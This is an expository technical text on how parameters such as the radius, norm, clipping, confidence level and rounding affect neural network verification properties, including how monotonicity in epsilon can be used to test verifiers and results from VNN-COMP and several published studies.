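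A proof carries over from one norm to another only if the region it covers contains the other region. A proof for the box with L-infinity radius 8/255 also covers the L2 ball with radius 8/255, but no larger L2 ball. A proof for the L2 ball of radius 0.141 covers the L-infinity box of radius 0.141/55.4, or about 0.0025. That radius is less than one grey level, so the box contains no 8-bit image other than the original.

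The same value of epsilon can allow very different amounts of change under different norms. Murray's L2 radius for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, is 0.3. An L-infinity radius of 0.3 on the same images allows an L2 distance of up to 8.4.

An L0 radius (L0 isn't strictly a norm) limits how many input numbers may change but not by how much, so the property needs a separate limit on the size of each change, usually the valid range. The property must also cover every choice of which numbers change. For an image of 3,072 numbers, a radius of 1 gives 3,072 boxes and a radius of 2 gives about 4.7 million. The VGGNet16 benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 includes changes to a single pixel, but the pixels are chosen at random in advance. Each of these properties is an ordinary box with most inputs fixed, and a proof for it doesn't cover changes to other pixels.

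### Clipping to the valid range

Clipping restricts the ball to valid inputs, as the range check in a specification does. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) writes the region to check as G(x) ∩ X_valid, the part of the ball G(x) that lies within the set of valid inputs X_valid. For an L-infinity ball, this means raising any lower bound below the valid minimum to that minimum, and lowering any upper bound above the valid maximum to that maximum.

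Clipping can remove the critical radius altogether. Suppose both inputs of the small network must lie between 0.05 and 1.5. At ε = 0.6, the clipped bounds are

0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.5
0.05 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.1

These bounds exclude the earlier counterexample, (1, −0.1). The margin is always either 2·x2 or x1 + x2, so it is at least 0.1 throughout the valid range, and the network is therefore robust at (1, 0.5) for every ε. From ε = 1 onwards, the box equals the whole valid range, so a query at ε = 1 is the same as one at ε = 100.

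This works only because every valid input falls in class A. A useful image classifier has valid inputs in other classes too, so a large enough ε still produces a violation.

At small radii, clipping removes much of the box's volume but only slightly reduces how far it extends from the image. A black pixel, for example, can't get darker but can still get brighter by the full 8/255. Every pixel can change by 8/255 in at least one direction, so the clipped box for a CIFAR-10 image still extends to L2 distance 1.74.

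When the network takes normalised input, the valid range must be converted too. For the channel in the first table, black becomes −1.99 and white becomes 2.06. Clipping normalised values to between 0 and 1 would exclude every value darker than the channel's mean, so a proof would leave out most of the changes it was meant to cover.

### Inputs that come in steps

An 8-bit colour value can only be a multiple of 1/255, but most verifiers let it take any value between its bounds. At ε = 8/255, a mid-grey colour channel can take 17 values in a real image, but the verifier also covers every value between them. If the verifier proves the property for all inputs within the bounds, the property also holds for the real images, apart from rounding errors. A counterexample is less conclusive because it may contain a value such as 100.4 on the 0–255 scale, which an 8-bit file cannot store.

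The critical radius can therefore be larger for inputs that occur in practice than for continuous inputs. Suppose the sensor behind x2 only reports values in steps of 0.3, including −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The nearest reading that breaks the property is −0.1, at a distance of 0.6. Robustness holds for actual readings at every radius below 0.6, although the continuous critical radius is 0.5.

Rounding ε is also risky because 8-bit pixel values change in whole grey levels. Rounded to 0.0314, 8/255 is 8.007 grey levels and still allows a change of 8 levels. Rounded to 0.031, it is 7.9 levels and allows a change of at most 7.

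### Rounding in verifiers and networks

Computers usually work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Zombori and colleagues give the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20. In 64-bit arithmetic the first sum rounds back to 10^20, so the answer is 0. If the two large numbers cancel first, the answer is 2020. A verifier can therefore analyse a slightly different function from the one the running network computes.

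Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can defeat a complete verifier, MIPVerify. They used L-infinity radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, and started from test images that the verifier had declared robust. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, so that the critical radius was almost exactly ε. They then used the verifier to help find the point in the L-infinity box where the margin was smallest. Finally, they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that point, staying inside the box, until rounding changed the network's predicted class.

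The attack was tested on 32 images from each dataset with five implementations of convolution, the main operation in image networks. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Success varied greatly between implementations, and Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

Those 82 cases don't give an error rate for ordinary queries, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved the images to the edge of what the verifier could prove. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to prove robustness so close to the critical radius, which protected it from the attack. Jia and Rinard had to design a network's weights to make CROWN issue a false guarantee.

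Jia and Rinard argue against verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than the gap. Zombori and colleagues built a network in which the error is far larger. One of its neurons computes ω − ω + 1 for a very large weight ω. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but a solver that adds it earlier loses it to rounding and gets 0, so it misses one of the network's two classes. They ran MIPVerify on an input of 0.75 with a radius of 1, which after clipping covers the whole valid range from 0 to 1. All three solvers they tried reported that no counterexample existed, for every setting of the weights in the test. The same trick can hide a backdoor in a normal digit classifier. They also found that adding very small random changes to the weights is a simple defence against this particular attack.

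Both demonstrations involved unusual inputs or unusual networks, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images. Murray's later experiments give a better idea of how much rounding matters in practice. They used a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic but assumes that the network does too. It certifies an input if the margin is greater than ε times a bound on how fast the margin can change.

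Murray searched over all 32-bit inputs and found false certificates for all three networks, but only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A second search used real 8-bit test images and the standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10) and found none. The problem is larger at lower precision, with counterexamples at radii of up to 0.009 when the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic.

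Murray then altered the weights to add a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an epsilon of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

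For a normally trained network running in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is unlikely to matter unless ε is extremely close to the critical radius. It matters much more when the weights come from someone who may have chosen them to exploit rounding errors. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish these cases.

Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball and requiring that much extra margin. This loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements of the network recover most of those lost. Another approach is to verify the network as a floating-point program, but general software verifiers do poorly at this. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the best tool, CBMC, answered 375 of 912 queries correctly and 69 incorrectly, and left the rest undecided.

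### Checking counterexamples in VNN-COMP

Rounding also causes trouble when someone checks a counterexample by running the network. While preparing the 2025 competition report, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025) announced that they would publish two sets of results, one with no tolerance for numerical errors and one with a small tolerance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) notes that fifth and sixth place swap under an alternative scoring scheme, presumably one that treats tolerance differently.

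Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance in earlier competitions was flawed because it applied to the query's constraints, including the input bounds, so it enlarged the region and changed the problem. For example, at ε = 0.4999 the small network is robust, and its query requires x2 to be at least 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs also allows the point (1, 0), where both classes score 1, which counts as a violation. One tool could prove the property while another submitted (1, 0) as a counterexample, and the competition could accept both answers.

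Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment and compare the outputs with the specification. If the outputs also meet it exactly, the counterexample is labelled CORRECT. If they miss by no more than 10^-4, it is labelled CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. With this second label, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers can't use the result to penalise another tool that answered UNSAT.

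Two opposite answers can therefore still both earn points when ε is very close to the critical radius. At ε = 0.49999, the small network's property holds, but the permitted input (1, 0.00001) has a margin of only 0.00002, so it would receive the second label. For this network, both answers can earn points at any radius from 0.49995 up to 0.5. The width of this range depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying both scores by 1,000 would make it 1,000 times narrower without changing any classification.

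## How the verdict changes with the radius

The small network is robust at (1, 0.5) for ε = 0.4, so it is also robust there for ε = 0.3, and nobody needs to run a second query to find out. To see why, take two radii r and R, with r no larger than R. Any input x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ r also satisfies ‖x − x0‖ ≤ R, so the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Two things follow:

- If every input in the larger ball gets the required class, so does every input in the smaller ball. A proof at R therefore covers every smaller radius.
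- If some input in the smaller ball gets another class, the larger ball contains that input too. A counterexample at r therefore defeats every larger radius.

Local robustness is thus monotone in ε. As ε grows, the verdict can change once from "holds" to "violated", but it can't change back.

The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, and it applies to all four norms, including L0. But everything except ε has to stay the same: the network, the reference input, the norm, the unit, the required class and the range of valid inputs. The argument still holds with clipping, as long as both balls are clipped to the same valid range.

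A counterexample disproves the property at every radius at least as large as its distance from x0, whatever radius the verifier checked. Suppose a verifier checks the small network at ε = 2 and returns (1, −0.2), which scores 0.8 for class A and 1.2 for class B. This input is 0.7 away from x0 = (1, 0.5), so the property fails at every radius from 0.7 upwards. A proof that the property holds at 0.4 doesn't show whether it holds at any larger radius.

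### Query refinement

Elsaleh and colleagues give a more general rule. They describe a query by an input region X and a set Y of undesired outputs, and the verifier looks for an x in X whose network output N(x) is in Y. A query q2 is a refinement of q1 if both concern the same network, X(q2) lies inside X(q1), and Y(q2) lies inside Y(q1).

Any input that satisfies q2 then also satisfies q1. So if q1 is UNSAT, so is q2, and if q2 is SAT, so is q1. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that the same holds for the subproblems of a branch-and-bound search, which lets a verifier reuse some of its work at smaller radii.

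How the rule applies to a parameter depends on how the parameter changes X and Y. Raising ε in local robustness enlarges X and leaves Y unchanged. Other parameters make the output requirement stricter, which enlarges Y. For example, the property might require class A to lead by more than m in the small network. Raising m adds outputs to the undesired set Y, so a proof for one m also holds for every smaller m. At ε = 0.3 the smallest margin is 0.4, so the property holds for every m below 0.4 and fails from 0.4 upwards.

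Unlike the radius, some parameters shrink the input region as they increase. For example, if a collision-avoidance property covers aircraft at least d feet away, a proof for one d also holds for every larger d.

When the parameter is a count, a proof for a larger value does not always cover a smaller one. An L0 property allows any choice of pixels, so a proof for ten changed pixels also covers one changed pixel. The VGGNet16 properties fix the pixels in advance, so a proof for ten chosen pixels covers a single-pixel property of the same image only if that pixel is one of the ten.

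### Properties that fail and then hold again

Monotonicity can break down when the same parameter appears on both sides of a property. Consider a network with one input and one output:

N(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 0.1) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.2)

The output is 0 up to x = 0.1, rises with slope 3 to 0.3 at x = 0.2, and stays there. The property requires |N(x) − N(0)| ≤ ε for every x with |x| ≤ ε.

| ε | Largest change in output | Allowed change | Verdict |
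|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | holds |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | holds |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | violated |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.25 | violated |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | holds |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | holds |

For ε between 0.1 and 0.2, the largest change is 3(ε − 0.1), which exceeds the allowance of ε once ε is above 0.15. From 0.2 onwards the largest change stays at 0.3, so it exceeds the allowance until ε reaches 0.3. The property therefore holds up to 0.15, fails between 0.15 and 0.3, and holds again from 0.3.

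Raising ε enlarges X but shrinks Y, so neither query refines the other. The input x = 0.2 is a counterexample at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.3 it is still permitted, but its output of 0.3 is now acceptable. A proof of the property at ε = 0.4 does not cover all smaller radii, because the property fails at every radius between 0.15 and 0.3.

Using separate parameters for the input radius and the allowed output change restores monotonicity. With the allowed output change fixed at 0.2, the property holds for input radii up to about 0.167 and fails above that. Another option is to bound the output change by the actual input distance, |N(x) − N(0)| ≤ |x|, which is a Lipschitz condition. The bound at each x then doesn't depend on ε, so the property holds for radii up to 0.15 and fails at every larger radius.

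The cGAN benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 has a similar link between input and output. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from the image. Each property confines the requested distance to a small range and requires the estimate to stay within a slightly larger range with the same centre. A proof with both ranges widened would not necessarily cover the original, narrower ones.

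Monotonicity also fails when a parameter moves the input region instead of enlarging it. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark, for example, tests a neural network that controls a simulated quadrotor. Its properties use a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number that should fall as the controller brings the quadrotor to rest. Each property covers a randomly generated ring of states, c1 < V(x) < c2.

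Raising only c2 or lowering only c1 enlarges the ring c1 < V(x) < c2, so either change is monotone. Raising both moves the ring outwards, so a proof for 1 < V(x) < 2 gives no information about 2 < V(x) < 3 and covers only part of 1.5 < V(x) < 2.5. The two best tools proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12, but these totals don't imply that stability is lost at a single value of V.

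In the one-input network, for example, |N(x)| ≤ |x| holds for every x from 0.05 to 0.1, fails for every x from 0.2 to 0.25, and holds again for every x from 0.35 to 0.4.

### True verdicts and tool answers

Monotonicity applies to the true verdict, which depends only on the network and the property. A tool's result also depends on its method, settings and time limit. On the small network, a tool that combines interval bounds with an attack returns "holds" below 0.25, "unknown" from 0.25 to 0.5, and "violated" above 0.5 if the attack succeeds.

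Loose bounds can make a network look fragile when it is robust at every radius. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks whose verdicts are known in advance. One of their designs subtracts two ReLUs that share an input. A one-input version has this margin:

0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.2) − ReLU(x)

The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the margin is at least 0.1 for every x. But interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLUs separately. Around x = 0, for ε up to 0.2, the first is at least 0.2 − ε and the second is at most ε, which gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 2ε on the margin. This bound reaches zero at ε = 0.15, so interval arithmetic can't prove the property for larger ε, even though the property always holds.

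A tool's answer can go from "unknown" back to "holds" as the radius grows. Many methods, including CROWN, bound an undecided ReLU from below with a straight line. One common rule uses the line x if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below, and the line 0 otherwise. For example, a network could have margin ReLU(x) + 0.1, a reference input of 0.1, and valid inputs of at most 0.3.

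| ε | Range of x | Line below the ReLU | Lower bound on margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.25 | x | 0.05 | holds |
| 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.3 | x | −0.1 | unknown |
| 0.5 | −0.4 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | holds |

The true margin is never below 0.1. The proof at radius 0.5 is valid and also covers radius 0.3, so a user with all three answers can replace the "unknown" at 0.3 with "holds". A method that optimises the choice of line, such as α-CROWN, can avoid this problem.

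Timeouts can have the same effect. A small change in ε can lead a branch-and-bound verifier to split the network's ReLUs in a different order, so it may finish at one radius and time out at a slightly smaller one.

Attacks can also succeed at one radius and fail at a larger one, for example because their step size depends on ε. This probably happened in the traffic-sign benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026, which checks each of nine images at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 grey levels. If the results list each image's radii in increasing order, as the pattern of answers suggests, the tool PyRAT found a counterexample for one image at radius 10 but none at radius 15. The counterexample it found would also have been valid at radius 15.

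On the same reading, eight of the nine queries at radius 1 were not settled by any tool. Each image in those queries may be robust at that radius, or it may have counterexamples that are hard to find.

### Proof rates from three to six changed pixels

When a verifier proves fewer properties at larger radii, the cause may be the network, the verifier or both. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, provide figures that help to separate the two. Their verifier, FocusBranch, checks L0 robustness, where the radius is the number of pixels that may change. They ran eleven classifiers of handwritten digits or clothing at four radii, using 100 images per network. The totals across these networks are:

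| Pixels that may change | Candidate instances | Proved | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 100% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

Two further networks, which ran only at 3 pixels, add 12 proofs from 14 candidates.

A candidate instance is an image with no known adversarial example within the radius. To find adversarial examples, Deng and colleagues first ran an attack called σ-zero on these eleven networks and recorded the fewest changed pixels with which it succeeded on each image. An adversarial example within one radius is also within any larger radius (monotonicity), so if the attack succeeded with four pixels, they skipped the image at radii 4, 5 and 6.

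Because of this definition, the fall from 100% to 56.8% in the last column reflects the limits of the attack and the verifier, not how robust the networks are. If the attack found every counterexample, all the remaining candidates would be robust, and a perfect verifier would prove 100% of them at every radius, however fragile the networks were. Each unproved candidate is either an image with a counterexample that the attack missed or a robust image that the verifier couldn't prove. The networks' fragility affects the number of candidates, which falls as the attack succeeds on more images.

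The networks correctly classified 1,058 of the 1,100 unchanged images, counting each image once per network. FocusBranch proved robustness to six changed pixels for 367 of them (35%), and 646 (61%) had no known counterexample. The true share of robust images is between 35% and 61%.

Results from other verifiers confirm that many unproved images are robust. On the same 740 candidates at 5 pixels, an earlier tool, CoVerD, proved 100 robust, an improved version proved 375, and FocusBranch proved 641. At least 266 of the images that the improved version left unproved were therefore robust.

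The number of pixel sets to cover also grows steeply with the radius, from about 80 million sets of three pixels in a 28 × 28 image to about 316 trillion sets of six. FocusBranch bounds many sets together and splits a group only when the bound is too loose. But the time limit for these networks was 30 minutes per image at every radius, compared with five hours in the original CoVerD experiments, so longer runs might prove more images robust at 6 pixels.

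Proof rates varied widely between networks. At 6 pixels, FocusBranch proved 55 of 62 candidates for one convolutional digit classifier but only 13 of 59 for a fully connected one. The attack had left similar numbers of candidates for both, so the proof rates alone can't establish which network is more robust.

### Using monotonicity to find faulty verifiers

If a verifier returns "holds" at a large radius and a valid counterexample exists at a smaller one, the verifier is wrong. Suppose a tool reports that the small network is robust at ε = 0.6 but returns the counterexample (1, −0.05) at ε = 0.55. Running the network on this input gives scores of 0.95 for class A and 1.05 for class B, which confirms the counterexample. Because the input also lies within 0.6 of the reference input, the result at ε = 0.6 is wrong.

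This check is useful because it needs only one verifier and UNSAT answers are otherwise hard to test. If the network still predicts class A on the supposed counterexample, the SAT answer is faulty and the UNSAT answer may be correct.

Most published methods for testing verifiers don't use this relation between radii. *DeepGalaxy* (Xie and Zhang, 2022) randomly changes networks and properties, for example raising ε from 0.1 to 0.15, and compares three verifiers' answers to the changed query. The paper reports five bugs, two of which developers had confirmed. Comparing verifiers can't expose an error that they all share, and a disagreement doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) settles disagreements by running the network on the claimed counterexample.

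A valid counterexample shows that the property fails at every radius at or above the counterexample's distance, so it can supply many test queries with known answers. These queries could help when a tool's results are otherwise hard to check. In VNN-COMP 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in a vision transformer benchmark, taking about a second for each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 within the limit of 100 seconds per property. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points.

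These results don't show whether ACT was right. The benchmark's designers removed images on which an attack succeeded at ε = 1/255, and they warn that the remaining queries may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tester could raise ε until an attack finds a counterexample, then run ACT at that radius, where a verdict of "holds" would be wrong.

The test works only if someone can find a counterexample. A faulty verifier that answered "holds" up to 0.7 and "violated" above it would look consistent on the small network, although it would be wrong from 0.5 to 0.7. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by building counterexamples into the test problems, including some that ordinary attacks struggle to find. On the 60 queries in the VNN-COMP 2026 version, SuperSimple's standard attack found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

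Troxell and colleagues also produce test queries with known answers by calculating the critical radius of small networks. For each wrong class, they solve an optimisation program to find the smallest L-infinity change that lets that class match or overtake the correct one. The size of the smallest change across all wrong classes is the critical radius, ε*, and monotonicity gives the correct verdict at every other radius.

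A radius just below ε* is a demanding test for a verifier. At ε = 0.4995, for example, the small network is robust, but its smallest margin is only 0.001, so numerical tolerances can easily affect the answer. Troxell and colleagues ran queries from their various designs and found several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

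## Properties with other parameters or with several

Epsilon limits how far an input may move. Other property parameters can set how much the output may change, how confident the network must be, or which distances and speeds a rule covers. A property with two or more parameters usually has no single critical value.

### Four definitions of robustness

Local robustness requires only that the class stay the same. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare it with three alternatives. All four properties cover every input x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, but they differ in what they require of the output N(x).

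| Definition | Requirement for every x within ε of x0 | Small network at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | the correct class has the highest score | holds for ε < 0.5 |
| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | ‖N(x) − N(x0)‖ ≤ δ | holds for δ ≥ 2ε |
| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | ‖N(x) − N(x0)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x0‖ | holds for L ≥ 2 |
| Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η) | the correct class has a probability above η | with η = 0.52, holds for ε < 0.46 |

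CR is local robustness with the class label taken from the dataset. The last column assumes that A is the correct class and that the L-infinity norm measures both input and output changes. Raising both inputs by ε raises h1 by 2ε, which is the most that any permitted change can move either score. The entries for SR and LR follow from this.

SCR requires outputs that are probabilities, which usually come from softmax. For two classes, softmax gives class A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), so the margin of 1 at the reference input becomes a probability of 0.73. For the probability to exceed 0.52, the margin must exceed ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. The smallest margin in the square is 1 − 2ε, so SCR fails once ε reaches 0.46, slightly before the class changes at 0.5.

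LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL), because ‖x − x0‖ is at most ε. The reverse fails for the earlier one-input network, whose output rises from 0 to 0.3 between x = 0.1 and x = 0.2. Its output changes by at most 0.3 within a radius of 0.4, so SR(0.4, 0.3) holds. But LR(0.4, 0.75), the matching Lipschitz property, fails because it allows a change of only 0.15 at x = 0.2, and the actual change there is 0.3. Casadio and colleagues note that some models satisfy SR but not LR for any L. That can't happen with a ReLU network, because its slope is bounded and a large enough L always works.

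SCR(ε, η) implies CR(ε) if the outputs are probabilities and η is above 0.5. With η = 0.4, the correct class could have a probability of 0.41 while another class has 0.45.

Neither SR nor CR implies the other. At ε = 0.6, the small network satisfies SR with δ = 1.2 but violates CR because its class changes. At ε = 0.4, it satisfies CR but violates SR with δ = 0.5 because a score can move by 0.8. Casadio and colleagues argue that CR is a poor measure for uncertain images. If a small perturbation lowers the probability of a "7" from 51% to 49%, the network violates CR, but a jump from 51% to 91% is allowed.

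SR implies CR when the original margin is larger than 2δ, because the correct score can fall by at most δ and any other score can rise by at most δ. For the small network, both this argument and interval bounds prove CR only up to ε = 0.25, for the same reason.

Casadio and colleagues also checked CR, SR and LR on small classifiers of clothing and traffic signs, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. LR held for none of the 200 test images in either dataset on any network. On the networks trained for LR, SR held for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, while CR held for 34% and 4.5%. The parameters explain part of the difference between SR and LR, because at ε = 0.1, LR with L = 10 limits the output change to 1, while SR with δ = 10 allows 10.

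The networks produced scores between −100 and 100 instead of probabilities, because Marabou can't handle softmax. The usual guarantee for η = 0.52 therefore didn't apply. A correct class with a score of 1 passes that threshold even if another class scores 50.

Lipschitz robustness (LR) is difficult to check because the allowed output change depends on the perturbed input x. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a simpler check in Vehicle, with both ε and the Lipschitz threshold supplied at run time. The aim is to find the threshold at which each controller passes. The check uses one output limit for the whole ball, so it is a form of standard robustness (SR). Any counterexample to it also violates LR, but proving that a controller passes doesn't prove LR.

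SR and CR are different requirements, but a tool for one can often check the other. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) shows how to convert an SR question about a ReLU network into a CR question about a modified network, and vice versa, under the L-infinity norm. Wurm also proves that violations of CR, SR and LR have short certificates under the L1 and L-infinity norms. A certificate lists which ReLUs are on and which output condition fails, leaving only linear constraints to check.

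### Why two parameters have a frontier

Suppose the small network must give class A a margin of at least δ throughout the square. In SR, δ was the largest allowed output change, but here it is the smallest allowed margin. The smallest margin in the square is 1 − 2ε, so the property holds up to the line

δ = 1 − 2ε

The pairs (0.1, 0.8), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.45, 0.1) all lie on this line. None of them is the largest, because raising ε along the line lowers δ. The line is a frontier that separates pairs that satisfy the property from pairs that violate it.

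The property is monotone in each parameter. A proof at (ε, δ) = (0.3, 0.4) therefore covers every pair with ε up to 0.3 and δ up to 0.4, and a violation at (0.4, 0.4) rules out every pair in which both values are at least 0.4. Neither result settles (0.1, 0.7), which combines a smaller radius with a larger margin. Mapping the boundary between pairs that hold and pairs that fail takes many queries, whereas a single parameter needs only enough queries to approximate one threshold.

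If one parameter is fixed, the other has a single critical value. With δ fixed at 0.4, for example, the critical radius is 0.3. The parameters can also be maximised in order. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) does this for changes in the brightness and contrast of an image, computing the largest brightness range first and then the largest contrast range. This gives one point on the frontier, and starting with contrast could give another.

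### Thresholds, shifts and changes to weights

The ACAS Xu safety properties published with *Reluplex* have no reference input or radius. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, and the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. These networks advise the action with the lowest score, so the property limits how badly "clear of conflict" can score when the other aircraft is far away and slow.

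All four thresholds are property parameters. A proof carries over to a greater minimum distance, a higher minimum own speed, a lower maximum speed for the other aircraft, a higher score limit, or any combination of these. It does not carry over when changing one threshold makes the property easier to satisfy and changing another makes it harder.

The property about an aircraft directly ahead uses a distance window of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, report that 20 checks of it with an approximate method produced 10 proofs, 3 violations and 7 inconclusive results. The proofs also cover any narrower window inside the original one. They don't cover an aircraft 1,400 feet away, which is presumably more dangerous.

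A Collins Aerospace benchmark tests networks that predict the remaining useful life of aircraft equipment from sensor readings. The networks output a single number instead of a class, so CR doesn't apply. Some of the benchmark's properties limit how much the prediction may change when readings change. Monotonicity properties move a reading steadily in one direction, with the size of the shift as a parameter, and require the prediction to respond in the expected direction. Range properties confine the readings to given ranges and require the prediction to fall in a matching range.

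A shift parameter may have no critical value. In the small network, raising x2 never lowers class A's margin, so a property requiring that the margin not fall holds for shifts of any size. On the Collins benchmark, Tumlin and colleagues proved 10 of 62 queries, found violations in 47 and left 5 undecided. These totals combine different kinds of property, so they don't show how large a shift can be before a property fails.

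A parameter can also limit changes to the trained weights. Storing weights with fewer bits rounds them, and Tumlin and colleagues model this by letting every weight in a layer change by up to a small percentage of that layer's weight range. A limit of 0.2% corresponds to 8-bit rounding. At that limit, for one layer of a digit classifier, they proved that 69 of 100 images keep their class, while an earlier method proved this for 13. The other 31 are undecided, and the result doesn't cover rounding in the arithmetic the network performs on its inputs.

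### Confidence levels in global robustness

Local robustness covers only inputs near chosen ones. A global version could require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. No useful classifier can satisfy this, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. Researchers therefore exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence, where confidence is the softmax probability of the predicted class.

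Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, compare two versions of this property, with a confidence level τ:

- **Asymmetric:** if x and y are within ε and the confidence at x is above τ, both get the same class.
- **Symmetric:** if x and y are within ε and the confidence at both is above τ, both get the same class.

The symmetric version allows a confident "dog" to become an unconfident "cat", which makes sense if a person reviews low-confidence predictions. The asymmetric property at (ε, τ) implies the symmetric one at the same ε and any confidence level of at least τ, but the reverse doesn't hold.

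The small network illustrates how much the two properties can differ. The margin is the score of A minus the score of B, so it is negative when the network predicts B. Confidence above τ means the margin is above t or below −t, where t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Moving an input by ε changes the margin by at most 2ε. Violating the asymmetric property requires the margin to go from above t to zero or below, which is impossible if ε ≤ t/2. Violating the symmetric property requires it to go from above t to below −t, which is impossible if ε ≤ t.

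| τ | Largest ε, asymmetric | Largest ε, symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

Raising τ exempts more inputs, so the property becomes easier to satisfy and the permitted ε grows.

For larger networks, verifiers find only parts of this frontier. Athavale and colleagues tested a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor values. At ε = 0.001, they proved both properties at every confidence level they tried, from 0.6 to 0.99. The results at ε = 0.01 were less complete:

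| τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | out of memory | violated |
| 0.7 | out of memory | timeout |
| 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| 0.9 | timeout | holds |
| 0.99 | holds | holds |

The symmetric frontier at this radius is between 0.6 and 0.9. The counterexample at 0.6 also violates the asymmetric property, which settles the case where the tool ran out of memory.

The meaning of "global" also depends on the input region. For the activity network, the region was the full normalised range of every sensor. For ACAS Xu, it included only distant, much slower aircraft, the same region as in the property with the score limit of 1,500. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) proposes restricting such checks to typical inputs. It models the data distribution and lets the user choose a probability level, which determines how unusual an input can be before the check excludes it.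 The verdict then depends on how well the modelled distribution fits the data.

Some studies fix ε and search for the lowest confidence level at which the property holds. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) calls this level the minimal globally robust bound. Approximating softmax can leave a range of confidence levels where the method can't decide whether the property holds. For one network in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), a related fairness property holds above a confidence of 0.999, fails below 0.969, and is undecided in between.

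The property can also hold simply because no input reaches the required confidence level. If the small network's inputs lie between −1 and 1, its margin never exceeds 2 and its confidence never exceeds 0.88, so at τ = 0.9 global robustness holds for every ε. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked for this problem in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. Their networks use logic gates instead of weighted sums, and their ε counts how many steps each numerical input may move. On the Adult census dataset, at ε = 4 and 5, no input reached the confidence level that their search returned, so those results guarantee nothing about any actual prediction.

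### Similarity in individual fairness

Individual fairness requires similar people to get the same decision even if they differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender. Its parameter is how similar they must be in their other attributes. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives each non-sensitive attribute j its own tolerance ε_j, so the property can allow a few years' difference in age without allowing the same numerical difference in every other attribute.

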